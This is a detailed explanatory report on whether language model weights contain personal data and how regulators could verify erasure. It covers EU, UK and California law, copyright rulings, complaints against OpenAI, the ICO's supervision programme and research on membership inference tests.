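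One of the Hamburg authority's doubts still holds under the EDPB's draft. The draft gives an example in which someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as identification. Similarly, if a model produces plausible phone numbers for a thousand people and one happens to be correct, nobody has learned much. But if an attacker can tell which number is correct, success against one person is enough to count as identification.

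The EU may change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments still under negotiation, would say that information isn't personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would add that the information doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person, which conflicts with the draft guidelines on passing data along. These changes would mostly help companies that pass on models but can't extract personal data from them. They would help a developer with the training data and a team of engineers much less.

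### Britain and California

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already rejected the claim that models can't hold personal data. In its December 2024 *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, it wrote that generative models may embed training data in a form that can be retrieved, with particular implications for models that anyone can download. The ICO returned to the question in a report of 8 October 2026, which sets out its position, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds that British and EU guidance for developers is broadly aligned but differs in practical detail, required documents and the treatment of sensitive data.

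The ICO also conceded that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. It said it was raising the matter with the government. A regulator has good reason to want help from legislators if it thinks models can contain personal data but doubts that developers can easily remove it.

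California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it, so the argument about tokens does not need to be settled there. But the act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information. If Ines lived in California and a developer had copied her page from a public forum, she might have no right to have her phone number deleted from the model, even though the act recognises that a model can contain it.

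### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within days of each other on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a copyrighted work. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found that both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics delivered to users counted as reproduction. The copyright exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the memorisation.

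According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, prompts that did little more than ask for the text or the chorus of a named song were enough to produce the lyrics. The two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court found them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model that made up each song, but the court disagreed. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, as long as the model could output them recognisably. The court left open how memorisation works, according to a passage quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

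This is almost the reverse of the Hamburg method, which starts from the mechanism and gives little weight to the output. It also shows that recovering training text doesn't always take a sophisticated attack. Song lyrics are easier to recover than a forum page that appeared once, though, because they appear on many websites and a model is much more likely to memorise text it has processed repeatedly.

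In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. It held that the model wasn't, because the weights did not contain or reproduce Getty's works.

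The two rulings reach different conclusions partly because the evidence differed, although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes them as a direct contradiction. The Munich court had recognisable lyrics in front of it, whereas the London judge decided the case on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored none of the photographs. A British court might reason differently about a model that reliably reproduced a particular photograph.

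Neither ruling is final. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". OpenAI decided to appeal the Munich judgment, and Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected that appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*).

Even a final judgment in either case wouldn't settle the privacy question. Copyright protects an author's expression, and a phone number or a diagnosis isn't anyone's creative expression. A model could paraphrase Ines's whole page without copying a sentence and still reveal that she has epilepsy. Data protection law also covers false statements about people, which a model may produce without copying anything. Its application depends on who could identify the person and by what means, a test with no real equivalent in deciding whether a work has been reproduced.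 The Munich court itself reached different results on separate legal claims. CMS reports that it largely upheld those based on copyright but dismissed those alleging that OpenAI had violated personality rights. A privacy regulator can still use the court's factual finding that weights can hold recoverable text, and follow its willingness to accept outputs as proof.

### What each answer would require a regulator to check

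If the Hamburg authority is right, verification is fairly easy. The regulator inspects the developer's storage for Ines's page, checks that the developer had a legal basis for training on it, and tests whether the chatbot still gives out her number. The last step needs only black-box access, and a reliable filter is enough to pass it. But if someone obtains the weights without the filter, data protection law doesn't cover keeping that copy on the Hamburg view.

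Under Opinion 28/2024 the regulator needs much more, including the developer's documents and, for any serious check on direct extraction, white-box access. It also has a sampling problem. Suppose it picks 3,000 people at random from the training data, tries to extract each person's data from the model, and gets nothing. It can then be 95% confident that the attack would work for no more than about one person in 1,000. If the training data covers ten million people, someone could still extract the details of up to about 10,000 of them, and the test requires the likelihood to be insignificant for each person. A sensible auditor would start with the people whose data the model is most likely to have memorised, such as those whose details appear on many pages. It would also have to repeat the check later, because attacks available in 2028 may extract data that those of 2026 could not.

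The comparison in the draft guidelines gives a more precise answer about one person, but it requires training a second model without her data. That is usually too expensive for a large chatbot, so the regulator would have to accept an estimate of what the second model would do. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the regulator would also need to know who holds copies of the weights and what each holder can do with them. The FTC never required a similar list from Everalbum.

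In California, one working prompt is enough to show that a system can output someone's personal information. Showing that no prompt would do so is far harder, and a developer claiming to have removed Ines's number would have the same difficulty in Europe. Once a regulator decides that the number is in the weights, the developer has to produce evidence that the weights have changed so that they no longer contain it.

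## Erasure requests to chatbot developers: the complaints against OpenAI and the UK supervision programme

Since at least 2023, people have been asking OpenAI to correct or erase what ChatGPT produces about them. In April of that year, Italy's data protection authority, which had temporarily restricted ChatGPT, welcomed its return after OpenAI gave people a way to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI told the authority that correcting the information was technically impossible for the time being. The privacy group noyb later filed two complaints about what OpenAI could do for someone who requested a correction or erasure.

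### The complaints against OpenAI

noyb filed the first complaint with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for his birthday, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. noyb also alleged that OpenAI hadn't properly answered his request to know what data it held on him. It wanted the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, order it to answer that request, and fine it.

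The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had made its Irish subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT in Europe. The Commission received the complaint in September 2024 and told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

The second complaint is about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third, and gone to prison for 21 years. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results, and to fine the company.

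By then OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that it searched the web when a user asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that Holmen could not be sure it was gone unless OpenAI retrained the model. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office was not solely responsible for decisions about the product. Norway's authority therefore first had to decide whether it was responsible for investigating the case.

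Holmen has a weaker argument for retraining than Ines Moreau would. Her phone number came from a forum page, which the developer can leave out of the next training run. The murder story was almost certainly not in any training document. The model probably assembled it from the way news reports describe other people's crimes, so there is no forget set to remove. If OpenAI retrained without any pages about Holmen, the new model would have even less information about him and might generate a different false story.

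Holmen needs the model to stop making unfounded claims about him. An auditor would have to check this by asking about him many times, in different words and languages, with web search switched off, because a correct answer based on retrieved pages reveals little about the model itself.

Blocking a name is a crude alternative. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had earlier falsely said went to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a common name that OpenAI told the *Guardian* one of its tools had flagged by mistake. A block like this protects one person from a false story, but it also stops ChatGPT from naming anyone else who shares the name. For a public figure, it also keeps users from finding true information they may have good reason to want.

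### The UK consultation on output filters

Many other companies also preferred blocking outputs to changing models. In May 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, opened the fourth part of a consultation series, asking how developers should build people's data rights into generative AI. The series drew over 200 responses, according to the ICO's *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people* (2024). The fourth part drew only 28, of which 11 came from the creative industries and three from the technology sector, so it provides little evidence of what developers can do.

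The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and industry groups mainly wanted to handle correction and erasure in the application around the model, particularly through output filters. Civil society groups doubted that filters work, because users can get around them with carefully worded prompts. The ICO concluded that filters may not be enough, since they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It said that organisations must be able to act on requests about the training data, and about the model if it contains personal data.

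A filter may still be all that Ines needs, but the developer misleads her or a regulator if it describes the filter to them as erasure.

The ICO also complained that neither developers nor the wider industry had given it "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical measures for honouring people's rights. Respondents wrote at length about machine unlearning, but mostly about its potential rather than its actual use. A January 2025 report for the EDPB by the researcher Kris Shrishak likewise reviews unlearning techniques as possible ways to erase data. A regulator can use such a review to ask a developer why it hasn't tried a particular technique, but would still need evidence from the developer's own model.

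A developer may also lawfully refuse an erasure request if it relies on legitimate interests to process the data and those interests override the person's. The ICO expects developers to weigh these interests for each request. It notes that this exemption doesn't apply to the right to rectification, provided the person can prove that the data is wrong. The man with the wrong birthday therefore has a stronger claim on this point than Ines, whose page is accurate, because he can prove the error with a birth certificate and she may have to argue that her interests outweigh the developer's.

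Ines's page mentions her epilepsy, which complicates the balance because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. Jameson describes draft EDPB guidelines on web scraping under which incidental collection may fall outside the strict prohibition, case by case, if the developer's activity resembles a search engine's, it did not collect the data on purpose, it would have found it genuinely difficult to know beforehand that scraping would capture such data, and it takes measures to prevent the data's spread. An output filter might well be one of those measures. But once Ines has sent the developer the address of her page, the developer will find it much harder to plead ignorance for the next training run.

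### One request through a developer's systems

Suppose Ines does send that address, with her name and phone number, and asks for erasure. The developer first has to find out which data is hers. Article 11 of the GDPR relaxes some duties for a controller that can't identify the person concerned. Trade bodies told the ICO that data in a model isn't personal data if the developer can't tell whom it relates to. The ICO answered that the developer must assess this case by case, tell the person if it can't identify them, and offer them an easy way to supply more information.

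The GDPR normally gives the developer a month to tell Ines what it has done, and the developer can extend this by two months for complex requests. A regulator could ask for the log of requests, with the date, decision and reasons for each. To check the log, it could submit a few requests of its own and see whether they appear.

The next stage is stored data. A developer may hold the page in the original web download, in versions that have been cleaned or split into tokens, and in backups. Contractors may have copies too. The regulator could ask for a list of these places and the results of the same search before and after deletion. The search should cover the phone number as well as the page's URL, because someone may have quoted the number elsewhere. It should also allow for different spacing and the French country code. For backups that the developer can't edit, the regulator could ask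 when they will be overwritten and how the developer prevents anyone from restoring the page in the meantime.

If the forum page is still online after the developer deletes its stored copy, the developer's crawler can collect the page again the following week, and it could end up in future training sets. The developer therefore needs a suppression list to check new material against before training. The list has to contain something that identifies Ines's data. If it contained a hash of her phone number, someone who obtained the list could recover the number, because French mobile numbers start with 06 or 07 followed by eight digits. That gives only 200 million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in seconds to see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the developer, which holds the key.

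The list entry proves only that the developer recorded it. A regulator would want the records of the filtering run for the next training set, showing which version of the list the developer used, and a search of the finished set. The regulator could also have the developer run a few invented pages through the filtering software, some containing a listed number written in unusual ways. If those pages get through, some real ones probably have too.

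The regulator should first check whether the model, with its current weights, can reproduce her details when the filter is off. Repeated prompting is unreliable for this. If the model gives her number in 1% of its answers to a particular prompt, 100 attempts will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 attempts will miss it about 5% of the time. An auditor with white-box access can instead read the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of her number. This removes the need for repeated sampling with that prompt, but another prompt might still produce the number.

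If the model reproduces the number, the developer should have to explain what it changed and show results from the same tests on the weights before and after. A different hash for the weights file is not enough, because any further training would change it. If the developer changed nothing, it should say so. Ines could then decide whether to challenge the refusal, which she can't do if the developer has told her only that it has "processed" her request.

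The last stage is the output filter. A filter that looks for ten digits in a row may miss a number written out in French words, or one that the user asks for backwards. It may also run in the consumer chatbot but not in the version that other businesses build into their products. The regulator could ask for the filter's rule, a list of every product it covers, and the results of attempts to get around it. Developers update their filters and models often, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests. It should also ask harmless questions about other people called Ines Moreau, to see how much the filter blocks by accident.

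### The dispute over retraining

Industry respondents told the ICO that retraining a model to remove the influence of personal data was either impractical or technically infeasible. For a single request this is hard to dispute, since nobody would propose repeating a training run that cost €100 million to remove one phone number.

But the cost per person depends on how many requests a developer handles together. A retraining run that honours 1,000 requests costs €100,000 per request, and one that honours a million costs €100 per request. If the developer was already going to train a new model from scratch, leaving out Ines's page costs almost nothing beyond finding it. Proportionality is therefore a strong argument against immediate retraining, but a much weaker one against leaving her page out of the next full run.

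The GDPR also gives this argument limited support. Industry respondents cited its exception for disproportionate effort, but that exception concerns a developer's duty to inform people whose data it got from other sources. Article 17, on erasure, has no such general exception. Article 25, on data protection by design, supports developers better because it takes into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation. But it also requires them to consider people's rights when they design the system, before training makes those rights expensive to honour.

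One large developer argued that the companies deploying a model should be mainly responsible for people's requests. That makes sense for a customer database that a bank has connected to its chatbot, but less sense for the model's weights, which the bank usually can't alter or inspect. The ICO replied that where a developer and a deployer are jointly responsible, they must work out which of them is best placed to respond.

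Civil society groups argued that if developers can't uphold people's rights, then developing and deploying the models is unlawful, and developers must retrain them on compliant data. They accepted that new technology may require new ways to honour rights, but they opposed untested ones and rejected innovation as an excuse. On this view, a developer that copied millions of people's pages without planning for erasure created the expense of complying and shouldn't be able to use it as a defence.

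This is a good argument about incentives, because a company that knows a regulator will accept a filter has little reason to spend money on organising its training data or on methods that make removal cheaper. But applying it strictly would take nearly every large chatbot off the market, including ones that hundreds of millions of people use, even where the model had memorised nothing about the person complaining. Few regulators would go that far, and if they have no other penalty they are willing to impose, developers can safely ignore the threat.

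The ICO partly agreed with each side. It did not demand retraining for each request, but it warned that an organisation's processing may be unlawful, depending on its lawful basis, if it lacks effective tools for complying with requests. A workable rule based on this position might require a developer to filter Ines's number at once, keep her page out of the next training set, and withdraw the old model by a stated date. A regulator can check each step, but it would still have to decide whether six months or a year counts as "undue delay". It would also need records showing that the new model was trained from scratch. A new version number doesn't prove this, because a developer can release a new version after training the old weights a little further.

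### Ten developers' commitments

The ICO then began to supervise the largest developers directly. It set up a programme in 2025 and chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, UK market share and use of higher-risk training data, as Stan reports. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had made changes or committed to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

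*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers that train on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that they have safeguards that "materially reduce risk". The last expectation is the most useful for verification because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But reducing a risk is a lower standard than removing someone's data, and a good filter could meet it.

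The commitments include stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, but the examples in Privacy Laws & Business are changes to documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment. These changes should help Ines find out whether a developer might have used her page and what grounds she has to object. The ICO can check the changes by reading the new text, but the text won't show whether a developer has removed anyone's data from a model.

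Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts some problems remain open, including how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them. In 2024, the ICO told developers that their processing might be unlawful if they lacked the tools to honour requests. In 2026, it decided to raise the problem with the government, which seems like a retreat by comparison, though perhaps a realistic one.

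The ICO is still concerned about the underlying risk. According to Poireault, it pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, and warned that the data may include passwords, email signatures and the keys that let software log in to other services. A company can change a leaked password, and Ines can change her phone number with some trouble, but she can't change her diagnosis.

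The ICO seems to have had more success when it acted before training. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) describes earlier changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and says the ICO's interventions included stopping data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations. If a developer hasn't yet trained on someone's data, the regulator only needs to check that the data stays out of training, which is much easier than finding out what a finished model has retained.

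The ICO says it is monitoring the ten developers' progress and will intervene where organisations proceed without adequate safeguards. It has not said that they must supply sworn statements like those the FTC required from Everalbum. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code could require developers to record separately, for every erasure request, what they did about the stored copies, the next training set, the weights and the filter, so a developer that had only installed a filter would have to record that.

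## Testing whether a text was in the training data: the Pythia experiments

A developer's records can show how it handled an erasure request, but a regulator may also want evidence from the model itself. Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts it. The idea began with classifiers. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked models built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, and found that black-box access could be enough to tell whether the training set had included a particular record, such as one of a hospital discharge.

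Researchers can measure how accurate such a test is only if they know what a model was trained on. Companies rarely publish this for their chatbots, so most experiments on language models use open ones. Many use Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

### How the test works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Ines Moreau's forum page was in a chatbot's training data. The auditor runs the page through the model and reads the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.61, and at 25% it is about 1.39. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so those texts tend to have a slightly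 lower loss than similar texts the model wasn't trained on. The simplest test flags any text with a loss below some threshold. An ordinary chatbot window doesn't show these probabilities, so the auditor needs either the model's weights or an interface that provides the probabilities.

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on them. A standard cookie notice will have a low loss in almost any model, while a page full of unusual names will have a high one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the simple test's many false positives to this. One correction that takes little computation is to divide the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well. Comparing the loss with that of a reference model that didn't train on the text usually works better. If Ines's page has a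 loss of 1.4 in the chatbot and 1.6 in a similar model trained without her page, the chatbot predicts it suspiciously well.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models. The auditor might train 64 on data that includes the page and 64 on data that leaves it out, then measure the page's loss in each. Suppose the loss averages 1.50 in the models that had the page and 1.60 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group and compares the chatbot's loss on the page with both curves. A loss of 1.52 would be about 3.3 times as likely for a model that trained on the page as for one that didn't, which is mild evidence that the page was in the chatbot's training data.

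For a large chatbot, each of those 128 reference models would require another enormous training run. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls the need to retrain models the primary obstacle to using such tests in routine audits.

### What a hit or a miss is worth

Researchers often summarise how well a test works with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data (a member) than to a randomly chosen text from outside it (a non-member). Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

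The AUC may not show whether a test can identify any members reliably, which is what an accuser most needs to know. A test that identifies a tenth of the members with certainty and guesses about everything else has an AUC of 0.55. A test that gives every member a very slightly raised score can have the same AUC, but it might catch fewer than 2% of members before it starts flagging more than 1% of non-members. A regulator could act on a hit from the first test but could do very little with one from the second. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 1%.

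Even then, the chance that a flagged page was in the training data depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it is run on 2,000 pages, half of them from the training data, it flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so a flagged page has about a 91% chance of being a member. If it is run on 10,000 pages of which only 1% are members, it flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged page has only about a 9% chance of being a member. An auditor who already knows that the developer copied Ines's forum can therefore conclude much more from a flagged page than one screening random web pages.

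In either case, the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a page was not in the training data. Among the 2,000 pages, the test leaves 900 members and 990 non-members unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged page is a member falls only from 50% to about 48%. If the developer claimed to have removed Ines's page, then ran this test on it and reported that it was not flagged, the regulator would learn almost nothing. For the lack of a flag to lower the probability from 50% to 5%, the test would need a true-positive rate of about 95%.

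A regulator can draw a more reliable conclusion by checking 100 supposedly removed pages. It should expect about ten hits if the developer removed none of them and about one if the developer removed them all. If it accuses a developer only after at least five hits, it will catch one that removed nothing about 98% of the time and wrongly accuse one that removed everything about 0.3% of the time. These figures assume that errors on different pages are independent, which could easily be false if the pages come from a single forum.

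### Near-random results on Pythia

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of five membership tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Members came from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, which the developers had kept out of training. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best score for the largest model was 0.579.

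The researchers suggested two main reasons why the tests worked poorly on the Pythia models. First, the developers had trained the models for only about one pass over the Pile, so most texts had a single small effect on the weights. Tests on other models worked better when training had involved more passes. Second, texts outside the training set shared a lot of wording with texts in it. For medical papers outside the training set, an average of 41% of a paper's seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set.

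Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7. They had typically taken members from before a model's data cutoff and non-members from after it, which guarantees that the non-members weren't in the training data but also makes them different from the members. When Duan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best score for the 12-billion-weight model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The tests were probably detecting new names and events as well as membership. The researchers couldn't reproduce the earlier studies' set-ups exactly, so it is unclear how much of those studies' scores came from the difference in dates.

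Das and colleagues trained a classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, without using the language model. On a popular benchmark built from old and new Wikipedia articles, it caught 94.7% of members (texts that were in the training data) at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published membership test. *CheckMIABench* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reports this result and then builds a cleaner comparison. The Pile's texts were in random order during training, so the researchers took a Pythia model from partway through training and used texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members. A word-counting classifier scored 0.505 on this split, about chance, so the words in a text did not reveal whether it was a member. Six published membership tests, run on models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, also failed to score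 significantly above chance.

The tests are also sensitive to small changes in wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with others of similar meaning, and the tests flagged the altered texts less often than texts that were never in the training data. An auditor might therefore miss Ines's page just because their copy differs from the version in the training data.

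### Thousands of reference models

The Pythia results could mean that a single pass of training leaves too little trace to detect, or just that the tests were weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by training more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and one billion weights. Each reference model trained on a random half of a pool of web texts, so every text was in the training data of some models and missing from others. Each LiRA attack used 128 reference models, because doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

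LiRA clearly beat chance, but not by much. When models were trained with one pass over the usual amount of data for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. The test worked better when models were trained on the same data repeatedly. After ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights reached 0.797, but developers of large models don't usually train that way.

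Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were. That would be a useful lead for an investigator but poor grounds for a fine, since 287 of the 1,000 accusations would be false. Many individual results could also change from member to non-member if the researchers retrained the target model with the data in a different order. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly concludes that LiRA is better for ranking records by risk than for identifying a few definite members.

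Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 members from the model. Even for the most exposed one, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. Ines's page might likewise be detectable in the weights even if no prompt would realistically reproduce it.

### The 2026 experiments on OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the training data and training recipe of its OLMo 2 models, which makes more exact experiments possible. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for the version with one billion weights. They used the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They chose each document at random from a pair of the same type and similar length and difficulty, and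 left the other out of training. The institute's original model served as an almost perfect reference because its training differed only in lacking the added documents, but a real auditor would not have such a good reference.

On documents that were new to the model and the researchers inserted once, the comparison had an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 3.8% of members, while a refined score that accounts for the noise in each document's result caught 8.8%. With the plain score, a flagged document would have a 79% chance of being a member if half the candidates were members, 17% if one in 20 were, and 0.8% if one in 500 were.

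Detection rates varied widely by type of text. With a separate threshold for each type, the plain score caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from the arXiv repository. Short, formulaic texts seem to be easier to detect, so Ines's forum page might be a better candidate than a long article. The test also caught more of the scientific papers that were repeated in training, rising from about 6% of those that appeared once to 14% at two appearances, 41% at four and 79% at eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because they come from only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

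The experiment also shows that a trace can fade without anyone trying to remove it. By the end of the stage, documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect on the model's predictions, because later training partly overwrote it. A drop in a page's score after a claimed removal could therefore come from ordinary further training. The final steps that turn the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect.

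Groups of documents were far easier to test than single ones. When the researchers compared inserted documents with their partners, they needed only 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a reference model that an outside auditor could obtain, an earlier published version of OLMo 2, they needed 87 pairs. The operator of Ines's forum, who has thousands of pages, could therefore get much better evidence than Ines could with one.

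The comparison texts must be the same kind of text as those being tested. Training the model on some scientific papers also made it better at predicting papers held out of training. This indirect effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. When the researchers compared groups of 13 held-out papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and using more documents doesn't fix this kind of error.

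In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 membership tests on larger models, versions of OLMo 2 with up to 32 billion weights. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was the simple correction for compressed size. Scores generally improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. When the researchers deliberately used mismatched members and non-members, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

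The same compression test scored only 0.517 in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, who had also matched documents by difficulty. Some of the test's apparent success on OLMo-Detect may therefore come from the texts in the training data being easier than those outside it, though differences between the models and the data could explain part of the gap.

### Why a false-positive rate is hard to establish

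*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not solve the problem for someone trying to prove that a commercial model used their text. The accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not trained on the text. To do this, they need to know how often the test would also flag models trained in the same way but without the text. They cannot measure this rate because they have only one finished model, don't know what else was in its training data, and can't afford to train others.

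Researchers usually measure the false-positive rate on other texts instead, but that rate can differ from the rate for Ines's page. Suppose half of all models trained without Ines's page would predict it unusually well by chance, and no model would do so for any of the 1,000 comparison pages. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but a regulator using the test would wrongly conclude half the time that an honest developer had used Ines's page.

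The choice of comparison texts creates further problems. Texts from after the cutoff differ in content from earlier ones, as the Pythia experiments showed. An accuser can reduce this difference by choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but then the method covers only material from that short period. The published cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that source long before the cutoff.

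Another approach is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the published version better than a version about Leo Osborne, because many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

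Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe an auditor who presents a membership test to a judge as proof that a company misused sensitive data. They found that such tests often wrongly flag close neighbours of real training records, which the company could point out to discredit the auditor. Duan and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they altered texts from the Pile, so which error is more common probably depends on the model and on how the neighbouring records differ.

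The argument by Zhang and colleagues is convincing when the auditor is an outsider who cannot see the training set. It is weaker when the auditor is a regulator, which may be able to demand the training data and could in principle make the developer train a comparison model. A developer could also hold back a random sample from each source before training, which would give later auditors a fair set of non-members. Wang and colleagues similarly ask developers of open models to remove duplicates from the whole dataset before splitting it at random into training and test sets.

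### Marks planted in the data

The accuser can avoid the problem by putting something random into the data before anyone collects it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. An auditor later checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with all the others the site could have chosen. If the model never trained on the article, and nobody copied the number elsewhere, the real number is no more likely to rank highly than any other, so the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*. If the auditor treats a rank in the top 1% as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The auditor can calculate this rate without knowing how the developer trained the model.

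Ines's phone number is a little like such a mark, because her phone company assigned it more or less at random. If the model, prompted with her name, ranked the number among the 2,000 most likely of France's 200 million possible mobile numbers, the chance of a coincidence would be about one in 100,000. That would be good evidence that the number is in the weights, but weaker evidence of which document it came from, because the model might have learned it from a site that quoted her page.

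Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. A writer can put a watermark in the text, a secret pattern in word choice that a model may learn and repeat in its own output. Or the accuser can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. This is so unlikely to happen by chance that the accuser doesn't need a comparison model.

Users can also check a deletion with planted marks. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for services that train classifiers on data from many users. Each user adds a secret pattern to some of their records and gives them all a label of their choosing. For example, a user might put the same few coloured pixels in several photographs and label them all "ship". A model trained on these records learns to answer "ship" whenever the pixels appear. After asking the service to delete their data, the user sends it new pictures with the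 same pixels and counts how many it labels "ship".

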